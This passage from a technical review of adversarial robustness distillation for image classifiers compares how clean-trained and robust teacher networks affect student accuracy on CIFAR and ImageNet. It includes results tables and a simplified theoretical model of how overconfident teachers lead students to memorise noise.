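| TRADES (1) | 88.64%, 48.11% | 0.54 | 62.37%, 22.24% | 0.36 |
| TRADES (6) | 84.92%, 52.64% | 0.62 | 56.50%, 26.87% | 0.48 |
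| LBGAT | 88.22%, 52.86% | 0.60 | 70.03%, 27.05% | 0.39 |
| LBGAT with TRADES term (6) | 81.98%, 53.14% | 0.65 | 60.43%, 29.34% | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT has 13.5 points more clean accuracy than TRADES (6) but only 0.2 points more robust accuracy. If the survival share had stayed constant, the clean gain would have added 6.4 points of robust accuracy. Compared with TRADES (1), however, LBGAT gains 7.7 points of clean accuracy and 4.8 points of robust accuracy, while a constant share would have added only 2.7. Whether the same student appears to support or contradict premise 3 therefore depends on the baseline. The table does support the claim that LBGAT offers a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, especially on CIFAR-100.

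Under 20-step PGD, LBGAT led TRADES (6) by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, but nearly all of that lead disappeared under AutoAttack.

Cui and colleagues also varied the loss on CIFAR-10. Adding a true-label term to the robust network's loss lowered its robust accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 55.50% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing the squared difference between logits with a KL divergence between probabilities lowered robust accuracy to 56.10%. Goldblum and colleagues saw a much larger loss of robustness from true labels, but their students trained only on clean images.

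### Adversarial concurrent training

Adversarial concurrent training (ACT), the method of Arani and colleagues, is closer to original mutual learning, because both networks learn from the true labels and from each other. With $r$ for the robust network and $c$ for the clean one, the losses are

$$L_r = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p_r(x')\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_c(x) \,\|\, p_r(x')\big),$$

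$$L_c = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p_c(x)\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_r(x') \,\|\, p_c(x)\big).$$

The attack maximises $L_r$, so it searches for perturbations that make the robust network's output both wrong and different from its peer's. On the CIFAR datasets, $\alpha$ is 0.9. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Network and data | Adversarial training | TRADES | ACT |
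|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.11%, 47.67% | 83.49%, 52.15% | 84.33%, 53.73% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.26%, 46.91% | 86.36%, 50.73% | 87.58%, 50.66% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.36%, 23.10% | 56.91%, 27.98% | 61.56%, 29.74% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.77%, 23.56% | 58.10%, 27.50% | 60.72%, 27.32% |

ACT's robust accuracy is 3.8 to 6.6 points higher than adversarial training's, but its clean accuracy is noticeably higher in only one of the four rows. TRADES achieves most of that gain in robust accuracy without a second network. Compared with TRADES, the clean-trained peer in ACT adds 1.6 to 1.8 points of robust accuracy for the ResNet-18 and none for the wider network, but clean accuracy is higher in every row.

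Liu and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for the wide network on CIFAR-10. ACT raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.50% to 53.73%, but a WRN-34-10 reached only 50.65% with ACT, compared with 50.72% with adversarial training. These results could mean that clean-trained peers help only small networks.

The numbers do not really support that conclusion. ACT's score for the wide network is almost identical in the two papers (50.65% and 50.66%), although the networks differ in depth. The adversarial training baseline, however, is 50.72% in one paper and 46.91% in the other. For the ResNet-18, the ACT results match those of Arani and colleagues to the second decimal under every attack, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the network. If so, the gain of 4.2 points compares results from two training recipes. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100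 entry for ACT on the ResNet-18 also matches Arani and colleagues' result for the WRN-28-10, which looks like a copying error that understates ACT by 2.4 points.

The ImageNet result is closer to what premise 3 predicts. For a ResNet-50 at 2/255, ACT raised clean accuracy from 65.70% to 68.20% and robust accuracy from 42.36% to 44.29%. If the survival share had stayed constant, the clean gain would account for 1.6 of the 1.9 points gained in robust accuracy. The perturbation budget is a quarter of the usual one, and the survival share starts at 0.64, so more of any clean gain can survive.

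Arani and colleagues interpret the higher entropy of ACT's predictions as a sign of flatter minima. On CIFAR-10, the mean entropy over the training images was 1.80 for ACT and 0.42 for adversarial training. But TRADES reached 1.68 without a peer network. Entropy is also an unreliable guide to flatness.

### A separate teacher for each kind of image

Some methods keep the clean-trained teacher away from adversarial examples. Balanced multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation (B-MTARD), which Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, uses two frozen teachers. A clean-trained network provides soft labels for the original images, and a robust network provides them for the perturbed versions. The student minimises

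$$w_c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{student},\, \text{clean teacher}\big)(x) + w_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{student},\, \text{robust teacher}\big)(x').$$

The method adjusts two things during training. One is the teachers' temperatures. Zhao and colleagues measure how much a teacher's prediction $P$ differs from the uniform guess of an untrained network, which for $C$ classes is

$$K = \ln C - H(P),$$

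where $H$ is the entropy. A teacher that is always certain has $K = \ln C$. At each step, the method raises the temperature of the teacher with the lower entropy and lowers the other's, within fixed limits. On CIFAR-10, $K$ was 2.25 for the clean-trained teacher and 1.34 for the robust one without this adjustment, and 1.25 and 1.32 with it. Almost all of the change therefore came from softening the clean-trained teacher.

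The method also adjusts the weights $w_c$ and $w_r$. It divides each loss term's current value by its value at the start of training to estimate how much the student still has to learn from that teacher. It then shifts weight towards the term with the larger ratio. For example, if the clean term has fallen to 20% of its initial value and the robust term to 60%, $w_c$ moves towards 0.25 and $w_r$ towards 0.75 in the simplest setting.

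The table compares B-MTARD with its predecessor, MTARD, and with RSLAD. MTARD adjusted the weights but not the temperatures. RSLAD uses a single robust teacher and gives the student the same soft label for both versions of an image. The student is a ResNet-18, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.20%, 43.49% | 56.16%, 19.76% |
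| RSLAD (robust teacher only) | 83.99%, 50.98% | 58.25%, 26.50% |
| MTARD (both teachers) | 87.36%, 46.18% | 64.30%, 21.31% |
| B-MTARD (both teachers) | 88.20%, 47.44% | 65.08%, 23.98% |

B-MTARD improves both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training. Compared with RSLAD, its clean accuracy is 4.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100, but its robust accuracy is 3.5 and 2.5 points lower. Adding the clean-trained teacher therefore seems to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

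Zhao and colleagues rank the methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, and B-MTARD scores highest. The average weights the two equally, so an ordinary network with no robustness still scores 47.3%. They also used the average to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which may favour methods with high clean accuracy.

### Whether the student copies fragile features

Liu and colleagues tested their objection to clean-trained teachers by changing the peer network in their own method. A robust ResNet-18 learned from either another robust network or a clean-trained one. It had high clean accuracy when its peer was clean-trained and high robust accuracy when its peer was robust.

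This fits the idea that the student copies features from its peer, but doesn't prove it. ACT and LBGAT match only the networks' outputs, and matching outputs under attack discourages the student from relying on fragile features. Suppose a clean-trained teacher recognises a dog partly by a faint texture. The student has to reproduce the teacher's output from a perturbed image in which the attacker may have changed that texture to resemble a cat's, so relying on the texture would raise the student's loss. In distillation on clean images, the texture is intact, so the student can use it without raising its loss.

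Cui and colleagues ran a better test of shared features, in which the clean and robust networks used the same convolution weights and differed only in their normalisation layers. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 27.05% to 24.02%, and clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89%. With the TRADES term, robust accuracy fell from 29.34% to 27.26% and clean accuracy hardly changed. Sharing features was evidently harmful here, possibly because the features conflict. But one set of weights also had to serve both networks, so a lack of capacity might explain some of the loss.

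### Soft labels that are almost one-hot

A clean-trained teacher's labels may also be a problem because they contain very little beyond the correct class. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues imply that the clean-trained teacher's mean entropy on CIFAR-10 was about 0.05, roughly what a prediction would have if it gave 99% to one class and 1% to another. The robust teacher's mean entropy was about 0.96, equivalent to an even spread over 2.6 classes.

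Softer labels helped in two sets of experiments. Zhou and Pei varied the temperature of a clean-trained teacher in their own method, CKTAT, on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher's temperature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.64% | 53.40% |
| 3 | 82.82% | 54.71% |
| 5 | 83.45% | 56.81% |
| 6 | 83.09% | 56.41% |

B-MTARD, which mainly added the temperature adjustment to MTARD, also raised both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. LBGAT matches logits, which may also matter because logits still differ between the wrong classes even when softmax has reduced all of their probabilities to almost zero.

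Sharp labels cannot explain the cases where a student does worse than it would with ordinary adversarial training, though. If the teacher's labels were exactly one-hot, the distillation term would become ordinary adversarial training, so the teacher would add nothing but do no harm.

### Conflict between two teachers

Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean-trained teacher and a robust teacher push the student in opposite directions. A small calculation shows how this could reduce robustness. Suppose that the student is perfectly stable and gives the same prediction $p$ for an image and its perturbed version. If the clean-trained teacher's label is $t_c$, the robust teacher's is $t_r$, and the two have equal weight, the student minimises

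$$\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t_c \,\|\, p) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t_r \,\|\, p),$$

and the best it can do is the average, $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_c + t_r)$. With two classes and labels of 99% and 60% for the correct one, the average is 79.5% and the remaining penalty is 0.143. A student that changed its prediction between the two images could match both teachers and bring the penalty to zero. Disagreement between the teachers therefore rewards exactly the instability that adversarial training tries to remove.

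Softening the clean-trained teacher's prediction from 99% to 80% confidence lowers the penalty to 0.024. Part of the benefit of temperature balancing may come from this smaller disagreement between the teachers, so the effects of sharp labels and conflicting teachers are hard to separate. RSLAD avoids the conflict by using one label for both images, which may partly explain why it is more robust than B-MTARD.

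Lu, Pang and colleagues, in *CIARD*, try to remove the conflict with a "push loss". When the clean-trained teacher misclassifies a perturbed image, the student earns a reward for predicting something different from it:

$$L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s(x), t_c(x)\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s(x'), t_r(x')\big) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s(x'), t_c(x')\big),$$

where $s$ is the student and the last term covers only the images that the teacher gets wrong. The method also retrains the robust teacher on the student's adversarial examples after the first 50 of 300 passes through the data, to prevent the decline in accuracy that Jung and colleagues found in frozen teachers.

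The push term rewards the student for disagreeing with the clean-trained teacher, whether or not the student is correct. If that teacher classifies a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, the student can be rewarded for predicting either "truck" or "dog", and only the robust teacher's term favours the correct class. The attack has a related weakness, because it searches for perturbations on which the student and the clean-trained teacher disagree and so may miss those that fool both in the same way.

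The measured effects are small. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retraining the teacher raised clean accuracy from 87.76% to 88.63% and robust accuracy under PGD from 53.84% to 54.03%. Adding the push loss raised them to 88.86% and 54.54%. CIARD was compared with B-MTARD under a different version of PGD. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 0.7 points higher and its robust accuracy is nearly the same (51.70% and 51.68%). On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is also 0.7 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 0.5 points lower. RSLAD is more robust than both, at 53.94% on CIFAR-10 and 31.19% on CIFAR-100. Most of the baseline figures in *CIARD* are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, so the methods were probably not trained in a common run, and differences this small could come from the training recipe.

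As direct evidence of conflict, Lu and colleagues point out that B-MTARD gave a MobileNetV2 0.95 points more robust accuracy under FGSM than MTARD did, but 0.17 points less clean accuracy. This is very weak evidence, especially since B-MTARD improved both accuracies for the ResNet-18. Measuring the angle between the two teachers' gradients would test the explanation much more directly.

### Images that are too hard under attack

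Zhou and Pei propose that the clean-trained teacher's labels are correct but too difficult for the student. They use a simple model of the data in which every class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. In their example, 60% of the images contain both features, 20% contain only A and 20% only B. A network learns one feature first, say A, and at that point it fails on every image that contains only B.

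Ordinary training always benefits from learning B as well. Under attack, however, a newly learned feature also gives the attacker a new way to change the prediction, and adversarial training needs time to remove this weakness. In the numerical example, each feature adds 1 to the logit of the correct class. The attacker can add 0.9 to a wrong class's logit through A, which the network has learned well, and 2.4 through B, which it has only begun to learn. The probability of the correct class under attack changes as follows:

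| Images | Share | Before learning B | After starting to learn B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 60% | $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.9}) = 0.52$ | $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{3.3}) = 0.21$ |
| Only A | 20% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Only B | 20% | 0 | $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{2.4}) = 0.20$ |

The model counts robust error as one minus this probability, so the average error rises by about 0.15 and training has no incentive to continue with B. (Zhou and Pei write 2.9 where their own values give 3.3, but the error rises either way.)

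By the same formulas, if training continued until the attacker could add only 0.9 through B, the robust error would be about 0.12 lower than before the network learned B. But B is harmful while it is half-learned, so the student needs help to get past that stage. A clean-trained teacher might provide that help, because it has probably learned both features and its labels can keep rewarding the student for using B.

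Zhou and Pei suggest that earlier studies disagreed about clean-trained teachers because small networks lack the capacity to follow these teachers' labels under attack. They ran five distillation methods with clean-trained teachers on CIFAR-10. One of these, IAD, normally uses a robust teacher and also lets the student learn from its own predictions. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD.

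| Training | WRN-34-10 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 86.84%, 56.83% | 83.92%, 51.71% |
| Adversarially robust distillation | 88.84%, 58.22% | 80.11%, 48.60% |
| IAD | 87.65%, 60.65% | 79.82%, 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91%, 60.46% | 86.93%, 46.00% |
| Low-temperature distillation | 84.42%, 58.80% | 80.85%, 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70%, 59.64% | 77.85%, 45.80% |

All five methods made the large network more robust and the small one less robust. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern, except that low-temperature distillation lowered it for the large network and RSLAD raised it for the small one.

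There are good reasons to doubt that capacity explains this pattern. Arani and colleagues found the reverse with ACT, which helped the ResNet-18 more than the wider network. Zhou and Pei list simultaneous training as one way to make a teacher's labels easier to learn, yet LBGAT, which uses it, did worst on the ResNet-18. Their results for LBGAT also vary a lot. Another table, apparently for the same network, gives 78.93% clean accuracy, 49.57% robust accuracy under PGD and 42.68% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.77% under AutoAttack for adversarial training.

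Their own method, CKTAT, gives further reason for doubt, because it lets what appears to be the same small network benefit from a clean-trained teacher. The student starts from the teacher's weights, then learns to match the teacher's softened labels on perturbed images. Without an optional term like the one in TRADES, the student had 86.54% clean accuracy and 50.01% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.6 and 6.2 points above adversarial training. With the term, clean accuracy was 83.45% and robust accuracy was 51.87%.

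The teacher accounts for a modest share of this improvement. Starting the student from random weights instead of the teacher's lowered clean accuracy by about one point and robust accuracy under PGD by 1.1 points. Removing the teacher's labels lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. Without those labels, the remaining loss would contain no information about the correct class, so Zhou and Pei presumably substituted the true labels.

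### Separating the accuracy gap from other differences

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the gap in clean accuracy between teacher and student. When Liu and colleagues replace a robust peer with a clean-trained one, the peer's clean accuracy rises, but its features and the softness of its labels change too.

Cui and colleagues compared two clean-trained teachers for the same kind of student. One was a frozen ensemble of two large networks, and the other was the ResNet-18 that LBGAT trains alongside the student. On CIFAR-100, students of the ensemble had 67.72% clean accuracy and 30.20% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 66.29% and 34.30% for students of the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's students had 89.00% clean and 55.40% robust accuracy, compared with 87.08% and 56.60% for the ResNet-18's. The ensemble was presumably the more accurate teacher, so a larger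 accuracy gap between teacher and student seems to have increased clean accuracy and reduced robustness here. But the teachers also differed in architecture and in whether they adapted to the student.

The ACT experiments come closest to varying the gap for a fixed pair of architectures. Arani and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\alpha$, the weight on imitation, and tested them with 20-step PGD:

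| $\alpha$ | Clean peer's clean accuracy | Robust network's clean accuracy | Gap | Robust network's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.29% | 85.94% | 9.4 points | 48.93% |
| 0.5 | 94.88% | 86.33% | 8.6 points | 50.62% |
| 0.7 | 94.42% | 86.24% | 8.2 points | 51.37% |
| 0.9 | 90.12% | 84.87% | 5.3 points | 55.12% |

For $\alpha$ below 1, the robust network did best when its peer was least accurate. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the peer lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy while the robust network gained 3.8 points of robust accuracy. The peer also became less fragile, as its own robust accuracy rose from 3.4% to 10.9%. At $\alpha = 1$, where neither network learned from the true labels, both fell to 10% clean accuracy, which is chance level.

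These results are evidence against the idea that a more accurate teacher is always better. They do not show that the smaller gap caused the improvement, because the peer's predictions also had more weight in the robust network's loss. A cleaner experiment would use frozen, clean-trained teachers that share an architecture but differ in accuracy because they were trained on different amounts of data. It would set the teachers' temperatures so that their labels have equal entropy, and give each teacher the same weight in the student's loss.

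## Why a stronger robust teacher can produce a weaker student

Neither a teacher's clean accuracy nor its robustness guarantees a robust student. On CIFAR-10, some of the most robust public networks produce less robust students than weaker teachers do. The best-supported explanation is that these teachers are too confident about training images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly. The problem barely shows in the students' clean accuracy.

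### Adversarial distillation and three later versions

Goldblum and colleagues introduced the basic method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Let $s$ and $t$ be the predicted probabilities of the student and a robust teacher, and let $D$ be the KL divergence between two predictions. ARD minimises

$$\alpha\, T^2 D\big(s(x'),\, t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, s(x)\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the perturbation in $x'$ maximises the student's cross-entropy with the true label. In most of their experiments $\alpha$ is 1, so the student simply learns to give, under attack, the answer that the teacher gives without one. With a WRN-34-10 trained by TRADES as the teacher, a MobileNetV2 reached 50.42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training and 21.69% for distillation on clean images.

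*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposed RSLAD, which does not use the true labels. The student matches $t(x)$ on both the clean and the perturbed image, and the attack maximises $D(s(x'), t(x))$ instead of the cross-entropy. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 51.49% under AutoAttack with RSLAD and 49.19% with ARD. TRADES, which needs no teacher, reached 49.23%.

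*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduces introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), which lets the student rely partly on itself by adding a term to ARD that pulls its prediction on $x'$ towards its own prediction on $x$. The term has weight $1 - t_y(x')^{0.1}$, where $t_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class on the student's adversarial example $x'$. The weight is 0.07 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.37 when it is 0.01.

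*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* describes AdaAD, which changes both the attack and the label. The attack searches for the image $x'$ on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, and the student then learns to match $t(x')$ instead of $t(x)$. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that using a single fixed label for every perturbed version of an image makes the student too smooth. Their best ResNet-18 reached 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack. Goldblum and colleagues had also tried $t(x')$ as the label in ARD, but it lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

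### More robust teachers, less robust students

Even in the ARD results, a much more robust teacher improved the student very little. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% robust accuracy taught a MobileNetV2 that reached 50.22%. The WRN-34-10 was 12 points more robust than that ResNet-18, but its MobileNetV2 student was only 0.2 points more robust than the ResNet-18's student.

The pattern is much clearer with newer teachers. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to distil robust networks from RobustBench into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table names each teacher after the researchers who published it and gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The fourth column shows how far the student's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best checkpoint to its last.

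| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Late decline | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Lee, WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Lee and Chung call a teacher effective if its students are on average more robust than a network trained with TRADES, which reached 46.46% in their experiments. By this standard the first two teachers are effective and the last two are not.

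The Gowal network made practically no difference as a teacher, so it is better described as ineffective than harmful. The ResNet-18 reached 40.85% with standard adversarial training and between 40.57% and 40.95% when it learned from the Gowal network through ARD, IAD, RSLAD or AKD (a related method that mixes soft and true labels).

The failure also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lee and Chung used a teacher they class as ineffective, yet all six existing distillation methods reached 17.7% to 22.5% robust accuracy, compared with 13.3% for TRADES. The failure is therefore best documented on CIFAR-10.

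### The capacity gap

The usual explanation is that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher. Zi and colleagues reported an effect called robust saturation. As Lee and Chung summarize it, a student becomes more robust as its teacher becomes moderately larger, then less robust as the teacher's capacity outgrows its own.

Teacher size alone does not explain the results in the table, though. The Rebuffi teacher, a WRN-70-16, is much larger than the Gowal teacher, a WRN-28-10, and slightly more robust, but its student is almost ten points more robust than the Gowal teacher's student. Lee and Chung also found large differences among students whose teachers shared an architecture.

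A teacher can fail even when it is the same size as the student. Lee and Chung (2026) distilled adversarially trained networks into students of the same architecture. A teacher from its best checkpoint reduced the student's robust overfitting, while a teacher from the end of training worsened it. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) also reports that students were most robust when the teacher stopped training at an intermediate point, including with RSLAD. In these cases the teacher's training matters as well as its architecture. Lee and Chung's late teacher had presumably lost some robustness itself, so their comparison does not show a stronger teacher producing a weaker student.

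### Teachers that fail on the student's examples

Zhu and colleagues tracked the teacher's accuracy on adversarial examples made against the student and found that it fell during distillation. Jung and colleagues later found the same for the fixed teachers in *PeerAiD*.

This cannot directly explain the failures of ARD and RSLAD, because both take the soft label $t(x)$ from the clean image, so the label stays the same however badly the teacher classifies $x'$. The 2022 paper on the benefits of distillation found that the choice of image for the soft label matters greatly when the teacher is clean-trained. A student that learned almost entirely from such a teacher's soft labels lost its robustness with AKD, which uses $t(x')$, but kept some with RSLAD.

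The remedy also had a small effect. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, Zhu and colleagues raised a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.05% with ARD to 48.66% with IAD. With a TRADES teacher, it rose from 49.92% to 50.17%. If the teacher's errors were the main problem, relying less on the teacher for the images it got wrong should have helped more.

### Adversarial examples that do not affect the teacher

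In their 2025 paper, Lee and Chung came close to the opposite conclusion. They found that ineffective teachers are barely affected by the student's adversarial examples. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation made against the student and $\delta_T$ the one made against the teacher. An example is transferable if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(t(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, t(x)\big) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(t(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, t(x+\delta_T)\big),$$

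so that the teacher's prediction under the student's attack is closer to its prediction under its own attack than to its clean prediction.

An adversarial example can be transferable even if the teacher classifies it correctly. Suppose that, with two classes, the teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers the probability to 70%, the teacher is still correct, but its output has a divergence of 0.154 from its clean output and only 0.022 from its output under its own attack, so the example is transferable. If the probability is 88% instead, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.193, and the example is not transferable.

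The last column of the table above gives the share of training images with transferable examples. Across a larger set of teachers, this share correlated positively with the student's robust accuracy. Ineffective teachers also gave much more confident predictions on the student's examples.

Lee and Chung connect this confidence to robust overfitting through adversarial variance. They imagine training the same student on many different training sets and measure how much the resulting networks disagree under attack:

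$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\mathcal{D}}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p(x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}}(x')\big) \Big],$$

where $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the student trained on dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $\bar p$ is the normalised geometric mean of all the students' predictions under attack. High variance means that a student's behaviour under attack depends heavily on the particular images it trained on. This variance was 0.006 for students of the Chen and Lee network and 0.306 for students of the Gowal network.

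In their most informative experiment, they kept the Rebuffi teacher fixed and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its soft labels. Adversarial variance rose steadily as the labels became more confident, and robust overfitting tended to rise with it. This points to confident labels as a cause, since the teacher's size and robustness did not change.

The evidence that transferability itself matters is weaker. Lee and Chung trained a student on only the 4,839 images with transferable examples and obtained 44.00% robust accuracy, almost as much as the 44.42% from all 50,000 images, so these images are evidently very useful. But training on the other 45,161 still gave 43.05%, only 1.37 percentage points less than the full set. RSLAD also never uses the teacher's prediction on $x'$ to train the student, which suggests that transferability is a marker for something else about the teacher.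 In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung describe transferability as a symptom rather than a cause.

SAAD, a remedy proposed in 2025, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial example, so confident predictions count for little. With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD gave a ResNet-18 50.34% robust accuracy, compared with 44.42% for RSLAD, while clean accuracy was nearly the same (84.27% and 84.28%). The weighting repairs most of the damage from confident labels, but SAAD still produced a more robust student with a less robust teacher from Chen and Lee, reaching 52.69% robust accuracy.

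### Images that a small network does not learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from four robust teachers. They took each network at its peak robust test accuracy and recorded which of the 50,000 training images it classified correctly under attack. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks got it wrong, and learnable if all 60 got it right.

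| Student architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

About one image in ten is unlearnable for a ResNet-18, compared with one in 32 for a WRN-34-10. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent the robust features that these images require. Every architecture trained on the same data, so mislabelled or corrupted images would not explain the difference.

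Another possible reason for the smaller numbers is that a large network has already memorised some difficult images by the time its robust test accuracy peaks. The results for individual methods suggest that the labels matter too. Ten WRN-34-10 students of the Gowal teacher all failed on the same 2,579 images, while ten students of the softer Chen and Lee teacher, with the same architecture, all failed on the same 9,682.

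### A model with two features

Lee and Chung use a simplified classification task to explain how these images cause harm. Each input consists of several patches, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. One patch contains a signal, and the others contain random noise. The signal is

$$\alpha\, y\, u \ \text{ for a learnable image}, \qquad \alpha\, y\, v \ \text{ for an unlearnable image},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. Both features are robust, because the attacker's budget is too small to erase them.

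The student is a network with one hidden layer and cubic activations. Its output simplifies to

$$f(x) = \sum_{r} \sum_{p} \langle w_r, x_p \rangle^3,$$

a sum over hidden units $r$ and patches $p$. The model forces every weight vector $w_r$ to stay perpendicular to $v$. The student can therefore learn to use $u$ but can never detect $v$.

Two teachers both classify learnable images with high confidence. The "bad" teacher also uses $v$, so it is confident and correct on the unlearnable images. The "good" teacher ignores $v$ and gives each class a 50% probability on those images. The bad teacher is the better classifier, and is bad only for this student, which cannot detect $v$.

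### Why confident labels lead to memorised noise

The gradient for a single image shows the mechanism. Let $m = y f(x')$ be the student's margin under attack and $q$ the teacher's probability for the correct class. The distillation loss and its derivative are

$$q \ln(1 + e^{-m}) + (1-q) \ln(1 + e^{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(m) - q,$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the student's probability for the correct class. Training pushes the student's probability towards the teacher's.

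On a learnable image, the student soon learns $u$. Its margin grows until $\sigma(m)$ is close to 1, which is roughly what the teacher predicts, so the gradient fades. On an unlearnable image, the student detects no signal, so $m$ stays near zero and $\sigma(m)$ near 0.5. The good teacher's $q$ is 0.5 on such an image, which makes the derivative almost zero. If the bad teacher is used instead, $q$ is almost 1, so the derivative stays near −0.5 and training keeps pushing the student toward a larger margin.

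The noise patches offer the only way to get that margin. Let $\xi$ be one such patch and $c = y\langle w, \xi\rangle$ the response of one hidden unit to it, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. With learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ training images, each step under the bad teacher adds approximately

$$\frac{3\eta}{2N}\, \|\xi\|^2\, c^2$$

to $c$. This is never negative, so the response keeps moving towards the correct label. It grows slowly at first and then faster and faster, since doubling $c$ quadruples the next increase. In high dimensions, the noise in one image is almost perpendicular to the noise in the others, so the student can memorise it without disturbing its other predictions. Eventually it classifies the training image correctly by recognising its noise.

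Memorised noise makes the student vulnerable on new images. The attacker is allowed to change every value by more than the typical size of the noise, so it can add the memorised pattern to a new image with the sign reversed. The student's response to this pattern can outweigh its response to the real signal.

The theorem on distillation has two cases. In both, the student learns $u$ with high probability.

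1. With the good teacher, all responses to noise stay about as small as they were at the start, and the robust test error approaches zero.
2. With the bad teacher, the student memorises noise from at least one unlearnable image, and its robust test error is at least about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The test contains only learnable images, so the damage extends to images the student could have classified robustly. The theorem covers very small numbers of unlearnable images, from a constant up to a small multiple of the logarithm of the input dimension. The good teacher's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of training steps, but the bad teacher's student memorises noise before that limit.

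A companion theorem gives the same two outcomes for adversarial training without a teacher. Robust test error approaches zero if all the training images are learnable and stays near 50% or higher if a few are not. The bad teacher's labels are so close to one-hot that distilling from it produces almost the same gradients as adversarial training without a teacher. This is consistent with the earlier finding that students of the Gowal teacher scored within 0.3 points of models trained with standard adversarial training.

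### The simplifying assumptions

The model is much simpler than a real network, with two classes, one hidden layer and two features that never appear in the same image. Its student never learns $v$ at all, whereas a real network might learn a difficult feature partially or late. The model also requires the bad teacher's confidence to grow with the input dimension.

The assumption that deserves the most caution is that the attacker can change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in such an idealised setting must come from the teacher's labels. However, attacking the noise patches during training would penalise a student for relying on memorised noise. The restriction may therefore make memorisation easier than it is in practice, so the theorem alone does not show that the same failure occurs in real adversarial distillation.

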